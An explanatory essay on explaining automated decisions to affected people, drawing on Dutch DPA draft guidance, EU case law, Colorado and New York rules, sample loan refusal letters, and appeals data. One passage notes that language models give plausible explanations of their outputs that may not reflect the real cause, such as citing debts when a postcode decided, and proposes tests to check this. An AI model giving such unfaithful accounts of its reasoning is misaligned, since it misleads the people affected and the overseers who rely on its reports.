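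Applicants have one way round this problem, which is to request a copy of their personal data. The general right to that copy doesn't depend on how the organisation made the decision. The Dutch draft treats scores that an algorithm produces about a person as part of that data, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). A refused applicant could discover that the lender refuses everyone below a certain score, but only by comparing their own score with other people's.

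People affected by a decision still need an explanation of the AI's output when a human was really involved. In the American hiring experiment, people made every choice themselves and still mirrored the tool's racial bias. US credit law requires lenders to explain a refusal whether a person or a tool decided, so a lender gains nothing by claiming that a person did. A similar rule for all significant decisions would require more letters, including some about decisions in which AI played no part, but rejected people would get reasons without having to prove how the decision was made.

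### Two notices for one refusal

Maria applies for a loan of £8,000, and the lender's system refuses her. The lender could send either of these invented letters.

**Generic notice**

> We used automated systems to assess your application for a loan of £8,000. Unfortunately, you do not meet our lending criteria. Our decision may reflect your income, existing commitments or credit history. You can ask a member of staff to review it.

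**Specific notice**

> On 3 November 2026, our credit model refused your application for a loan of £8,000. No member of staff took part in the decision. The main reason was your existing loan repayments, which we put at £610 a month. This includes £240 a month for a car loan that our credit agency, Northfield, listed as open on 28 October. We also used your stated income of £2,100 a month. At that income, we would have approved the loan if your repayments had been £460 a month or less. You can send us corrections, give us your views, challenge the decision or ask a member of staff to review it.

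Maria repaid the car loan in September. If she gets the generic notice, she can ask for a review, but she won't know what evidence to send, and the reviewer might confirm the refusal based on the same incorrect record. With the specific notice, she can send proof that she repaid the loan and point out that her repayments are £370 a month, well below the limit.

| What Maria can contest with the specific notice | The detail that makes it possible |
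|---|---|
| The lender counted a loan that no longer exists | The £240 for the car loan |
| The credit agency's record is out of date | The agency's name and the date of the record |
| The correction should change the result | The limit of £460 |
| Nobody has considered her circumstances | The statement that no member of staff took part |

The specific notice is also useful if the figures are right. Maria would know that an appeal based on her repayments was unlikely to succeed, and that she might qualify after repaying some debt. The ICO warns that incomplete explanations lead to unnecessary challenges, which create extra work for the organisation.

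The Dutch draft cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. The generic notice uses "may" so that the lender commits to no reason. Precise wording can be just as unhelpful. In the draft's example of a bad explanation, an applicant is told that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1".

A true explanation can still leave out what the person needs. Suppose the lender's model is

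score = 500 + 0.1 × monthly income − 0.5 × monthly repayments

and it approves applicants who score at least 480. Maria's score is 500 + 210 − 305 = 405. She would have reached 480 with repayments of £460, but also with her current repayments and an income of £2,850. If the lender mentions only the second route, Maria will think she needs a better-paid job, and the false record of the car loan will stay hidden. A comparison with a different outcome is therefore not enough unless the lender also gives the data it used.

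Even the specific notice wouldn't reveal most kinds of discrimination, because it gives only the main reason. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man whose loan application was rejected automatically. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He found this out only because someone compared his result with that of a person of another sex or language. A notice that covers only income and debts wouldn't include that comparison.

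### Opaque systems and language models

The lender can easily explain Maria's refusal because her score depends in a simple way on only two factors. The Dutch draft calls such models "insightful" because they are linear (equal changes in an input produce equal changes in the result), are monotone (the result always moves in the same direction as an input increases) and have few interacting factors. In the draft's example, a model prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can check that an 80-square-metre house comes to €500,000.

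For more complicated models, the draft discusses two techniques. One estimates how much each factor contributed to a result, using tools such as SHAP and LIME. The other looks for changes to the data that would have produced a different result. But it cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. For the most opaque models, the authority sees no technique that yet explains their decisions sufficiently. It expects organisations to establish, before they use a system, whether they can explain its decisions.

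Language models raise a further problem because they readily produce explanations for their outputs, which the authority doesn't accept as explanations under the GDPR. In its example, someone asks a model for the square root of 9 and it outputs 3. The further output that 3 times 3 is 9 would justify the answer but wouldn't describe how the model produced it. Similarly, a model might give Maria's debts as the reason she was refused when her postcode was the deciding factor.

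A deployer can test that without relying on the model's own account. Suppose the lender runs Maria's file 20 times with the car loan and 20 times without it, and the model refuses her 18 times with the loan and 3 times without it. That would be good evidence that the loan mattered. The test also fits the Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* that organisations could explain how a change in the data would have altered the result.

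The test has limits because lower repayments may not always improve an applicant's chances with an opaque model. The model could approve Maria with repayments of £460 but refuse her again at £370, so a letter giving £460 as the limit would mislead her. The lender would have to run the model on the corrected figure. If the model refused her in only 11 of 20 runs, an honest explanation would include chance, and the lender shouldn't be using the model to decide loan applications.

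It isn't clear whether such tests would satisfy the Dutch authority. Its draft guidance is stricter about opaque models than the Court's suggestion seems to require, and it may change. According to CPDP's conference notice *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the consultation closed on 26 May 2026 and the authority planned to publish the guidance later that year.

One solution is to have the language model extract facts from documents and let a simple rule decide. The deployer can then tell the applicant the extracted facts and the rule, which are the real reasons for the decision, and the applicant can correct any fact the model misread. This may be less accurate than letting the model judge the whole file, but the deployer should measure any loss of accuracy before claiming it needs the opaque method.

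An official can also make the decision and adopt reasons that a language model drafted. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that public authorities can sometimes meet their duty to give reasons this way, and emphasises that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. The drafted reasons must justify the official's decision, not describe the model's calculation. They are honest only if the official has checked them and would have refused the application on those grounds.

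### Trade secrets

Companies that sell scoring systems often argue that explanations would reveal their methods. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court rejected a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation. If a company claims that information is protected, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

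The Dutch draft requires the company to identify a real protected interest and explain as much as it can. It must also tell the person that it has limited the explanation, why, and how to complain or go to court, according to PPC Land.

Colorado gives companies more discretion over what to withhold. A deployer doesn't have to disclose trade secrets, but it must tell the consumer if it withholds information for that reason. The supplier can also withhold information from the deployer if it tells the deployer it is doing so. The consumer can complain to the attorney general, but the Act doesn't let anyone sue privately over a missing notice. Most companies also get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. Companies can therefore exaggerate claims of secrecy much more easily in Colorado.

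The worry about secrecy has some basis. Maria's letter gives a repayment limit of £460 at an income of £2,100. If another applicant with an income of £3,000 gets a limit of £640, the two of them can work out the lender's whole rule, which is £40 plus a fifth of monthly income. But a competitor could probably guess such a simple rule anyway. Working out a linear model with 100 factors would take about 100 suitable letters, each disclosing every input. Telling each applicant only the few factors that mattered most reveals much less and is usually what the applicant needs.

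### Gaming

Deployers also worry that people who know the reasons for a decision will change their behaviour to get a better score. Sometimes the deployer should want this. If Maria repays a debt to qualify for the loan, she becomes a safer borrower. But if she learns that the system favours people who apply on weekday mornings, she can apply then without becoming any safer, and the system's predictions get worse.

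The risk of gaming is therefore highest when a system relies on details that are easy to change and don't cause the outcome. These details are also the hardest to defend to the person they count against. A deployer that fears gaming should therefore first ask why it uses them.

Fraud detection is the strongest case for secrecy. If a benefits agency tells claimants that it investigates transfers above £900, some will send £890. SB 26-189 doesn't require disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes. The Dutch draft allows limits on explanations only where there is a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation, and even then it doesn't allow a complete refusal to explain. The agency could keep the £900 limit secret but still tell a claimant which transfer it questioned, so that an honest claimant could show where the money came from.

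### Too many notices

A jobseeker who sends 100 applications would need an hour and 40 minutes to read all the notices, at one minute each. Most jobseekers would probably skip them, and many of the notices would contain nothing they could act on. Advance notice is most useful when it offers a choice, such as California's opt-out, or lets someone correct a record before the system uses it.

The Dutch draft recommends giving the information in layers. According to Hogan Lovells, the first layer covers the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data, and the person can click through to a fuller explanation. Layering gives everyone less to read, but the lender has to put the decisive fact in the first layer, because Maria may not find the car loan if it is three clicks away.

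Deployers could also send detailed notices only to people with an unfavourable result, as Colorado does. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants on its standard terms, only the other 300 need a specific explanation. Explaining only on request would reduce the number further but would miss people who don't know their rights. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 residents published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, according to PPC Land. Once a lender's system can produce the explanation, adding it to a refusal letter costs little, so there is a good case for sending it automatically.

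## Does telling people change the outcome?

A good refusal letter gives Maria what she needs to challenge a mistake about her car loan. But the refusal changes only if the lender sends the letter, Maria reads, understands and acts on it, and somebody then really reviews her case.

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claimants. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 80 refusals and 920 stand. The table shows one hypothetical way to reach these totals.

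| Step | Claimants who get this far |
|---|---|
| The agency wrongly refuses the claim | 1,000 |
| The agency sends a proper notice | 900 |
| The claimant reads it | 600 |
| The claimant understands what to challenge and how | 300 |
| The claimant appeals | 100 |
| A reviewer reverses the refusal | 80 |

Doubling the number of appeals would add 80 corrections, while perfect reviewers would add only 20, because most wrong decisions never reach a reviewer.

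### Notices that are missing or hard to find

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to notify applicants and to publish a yearly audit of the tool's results by race and sex. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these notices and audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, they found audits for 18 and notices for 13. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 12 had a notice.

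The other 378 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may send the notice only after someone applies, which the students didn't do. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tools. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer owed one.

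The notices that exist don't help applicants much. Students searching for a notice often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 pages. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audits were audits, and only three of the notices described the kinds of data the tool used. Some of the supposed notices were statements that the company didn't use automated tools.

Employers may also publish only the favorable audits. An audit divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. A later search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports by early November 2024, a small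 number for a city of New York's size.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The enforcing department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain, only 3 reached the right office.

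Two complaints are weak evidence that applicants are satisfied. The department relies on complaints to find violations, and an applicant who never got a notice wouldn't know to complain. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had the most trouble with employers that hadn't disclosed their use of AI, so applicants often didn't know about it. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which nobody can work out from the published notices.

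The law changed at least one employer's behaviour without anyone reading a notice. The employer told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on how biased its recruiters are, which no law requires it to publish.

### Knowing that there is something to challenge

People may not suspect that software was involved in a refusal. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which 87% of respondents thought that algorithms probably explained why someone who had been shopping for party supplies kept seeing party adverts. Only 39% thought so for a jobseeker who kept getting rejections from large companies, and 36% for a man who waited years for social housing and was never invited to a viewing.

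In the housing case, which was real, a man named Jason discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him in the first round. He found the error only because he was suspicious and asked for a copy of his data.

The survey probably overstates how many people know their rights. It found that 63% knew about the right to human intervention, but 37% also believed in a right that the researchers had invented, the right "not to be treated by a computer". Suppose people who didn't know about human intervention said yes to it just as often. If *k* is the share who really knew, then

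*k* + 0.37 × (1 − *k*) = 0.63

and *k* is about 41%. The respondents were also members of a citizens' panel, and only 15% of those invited completed the questionnaire, so they may be better informed than most people.

People who know about a bad decision don't always complain. Nineteen percent of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them and couldn't explain it. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% complained to nobody. Among those who didn't complain, 31% didn't know they could, and 27% didn't know where or how. A clear notice would help with both problems, but it would do less for the 18% who saw no point in complaining. These percentages come from only about 110 people, and the decisions weren't necessarily automated.

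### Who appeals, and who wins

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require approval before a patient gets treatment. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

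That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so about 9% of all denials were reversed. These figures are close to those in the benefits example, but that example starts with 1,000 refusals known to be wrong, and nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. The insurers' data also don't separate denials that involved AI from those that people made alone, so they show how an appeals system works but not how often AI makes mistakes.

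Some reversals may not reflect a mistake, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. But there is some reason to think many of the 3.6 million unchallenged denials would also have been reversed on appeal. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the reversal rate stayed above 80% every year. If the extra appeals had been much weaker, the rate should have fallen, unless the mix of treatments or the insurers' standards also changed. Even if only one in five of these denials would have been reversed, that is about 725,000 people, nearly twice as many as the appeals helped.

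Reversal rates ranged from 51% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, where patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for far fewer treatments, the rate was 28.7% in 2022. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were careful or that the reviewers merely confirmed them. To find out which, an insurer could have a second doctor judge a sample of rejected appeals without seeing the earlier decisions.

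Medicare patients also have a doctor who has already decided that they need the treatment and can help them argue for it. Most people refused by a system, including rejected jobseekers, lack such support, so I expect fewer appeals in hiring even if the notices are equally good.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a similar process of online platforms. A platform that removes a post must generally give its reasons and disclose any use of automated tools. Except at small companies, the user can then complain through an internal process that the platform may not fully automate. Platforms must also report complaints and reversals. Because human moderators remove posts too, an overall reversal rate measures the software's errors no better than the Medicare figure does. To measure those errors, platforms would have to report reversals of software and human removals separately. Users tend to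 notice when a post disappears, which is easier to detect than being left off an employer's shortlist that jobseekers can't see.

### Trust, deterrence and perceived fairness

Deployers have a reason not to disclose that they use AI, because people may think less of them for it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Changing the wording of the disclosure didn't prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making disclosure compulsory.

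Those experiments studied people and organisations that used AI in their own work, such as professors, analysts and investment funds. They didn't test how rejected applicants feel about an employer's screening tool, so the size of the effect may be quite different there. An effect in the same direction is still plausible, because a government survey that the ICO cites found that 91% of UK adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input.

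In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. Suppose an employer loses 10 points of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed. If it cares only about its reputation, it will stay silent when the chance of exposure is below 50%, and in New York the chance has been far below that. If regulators enforced a duty to disclose, silence would lose its advantage, because an honest employer's competitors would have to disclose too.

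Less trust can be a good result when the tool is unreliable. An applicant is then right to distrust it, and may be more likely to check the data and appeal. A notice that made everyone trust an unreliable tool would be worse than one that lowered their trust.

There is less evidence on whether notices deter people from applying. *Null Compliance* cites experiments on equal opportunity and diversity statements as the nearest evidence. These statements can reduce applications from minority jobseekers. They can also encourage minority applicants to reveal information that biased recruiters then use against them. An AI notice has a different message, so the effect might not carry over, but these studies are a good reason not to assume that a well-meant statement is harmless. Under Local Law 144, applicants who dislike the tool can often only apply elsewhere, because the employer needn't offer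 another assessment unless some other law requires it.

Mentioning a human reviewer might make a process seem fairer. In research that the ICO commissioned on automated hiring, participants put great weight on meaningful human oversight. However, they were describing what they want, and an employer would need an experiment to learn how applicants react to an actual letter. It could add the sentence "a recruiter reviewed this decision" to half its rejection letters, chosen at random from cases where it is true, and compare how fair applicants find the process and how many of them appeal. A drop in appeals would be helpful only if the reviews were careful. After a 20-second review, the sentence would harm applicants by discouraging them from challenging a decision that was barely checked.

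### Who does the work of finding errors?

A serious objection to notices is that they make the victims of a system responsible for correcting it. A claimant has to work out how to answer a letter, perhaps with no income in the meantime, and without the data, software and paid staff that the deployer has. People who struggle with forms are more likely to need to appeal but less likely to do so.

Appeals can therefore create inequality even when the system treats everyone alike. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 wrongly refused claimants have an adviser and 500 don't. If 18% of the first group appeal and 2% of the second, the overall appeal rate is still 10%. With the same 80% success rate, the agency corrects 72 refusals for people with advisers and 8 for people without. Readers couldn't see this difference in a report that gave only the total of 80.

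The usual reply is that one person's appeal can help others, because the deployer learns from each reversal where its system fails. Suppose that in 48 of the 80 successful appeals, the system had counted a closed bank account as savings. If the same error caused 60% of the other 920 wrongful refusals, the agency can search for it and reopen 552 cases whose claimants never appealed. Together with the 80 successful appeals, that would correct 632 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals and leave 368 in place.

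I think this is the best argument for appeals, but it is about what a deployer could do with reversals, and there is little sign that Medicare Advantage insurers do it. Their reversal rate on appeal stayed above 80% for six years, and they denied 7.7% of requests in 2024, up from 7.4% in 2022. Missing documents don't fully excuse this, because an insurer that keeps reversing denials once a document arrives could ask for the document before denying the request.

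Appeals also can't reveal a fault that affects only people who don't appeal. If the system misreads handwritten forms, and the people who fill in forms by hand rarely have advisers to help them appeal, the agency may see no reversals in their cases. The agency still needs to check a random sample of refusals.

Organisations can take over some of the work, as the human rights association did for the French Uber drivers. Its complaint led to three Dutch fines. In the latest case, the authority also found that Uber hadn't adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions, according to PPC Land (2026). A union or charity can compare many cases and notice patterns that no single driver could see. But this process is slow. The latest fine came about four years after the last deactivation, and Uber has appealed. The drivers also knew immediately that something had happened, because they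 could no longer work.

### What the safeguards cost

The ICO's draft impact assessment estimates the cost of only a small part of this. It assumes a manager takes 3 hours and 10 minutes to read the ICO's guidance, at £35 an hour, which comes to about £111 per organisation. If all the estimated 44,000 UK businesses that automate decisions read it once, the total is about £4.9 million. The ICO treats £111 as a lower bound because several teams in a large organisation will have to read the guidance.

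The assessment gives no figures for the bigger costs, which are updating contracts and internal processes, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering people's requests. It attributes most of these to the legislation, so they fall largely outside an assessment of the guidance. That is reasonable, but it means £111 is not the full cost of giving people notice and a human review.

As a rough calculation, suppose the benefits agency refuses 5,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly refused claimants and 2% of the correctly refused ones appeal, the agency gets 180 appeals. At one hour per review and the ICO's figure of £35 an hour, the reviews cost £6,300, or about £79 for each of the 80 corrections. Better notices that doubled both appeal rates would double the total cost and the number of corrections, so the cost per correction would stay the same. If the notices mainly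 encouraged people with good grounds to appeal, as a specific explanation should, each correction would cost less.

The agency's budget is a poor guide to whether this is worthwhile. The ICO observes that when automated decisions go wrong, the person affected often suffers delay, stress or an unfair outcome. If each wrongly refused claim was worth £1,000, the 920 people who got no correction lost £920,000 in total, and the agency's accounts would show that as money saved.
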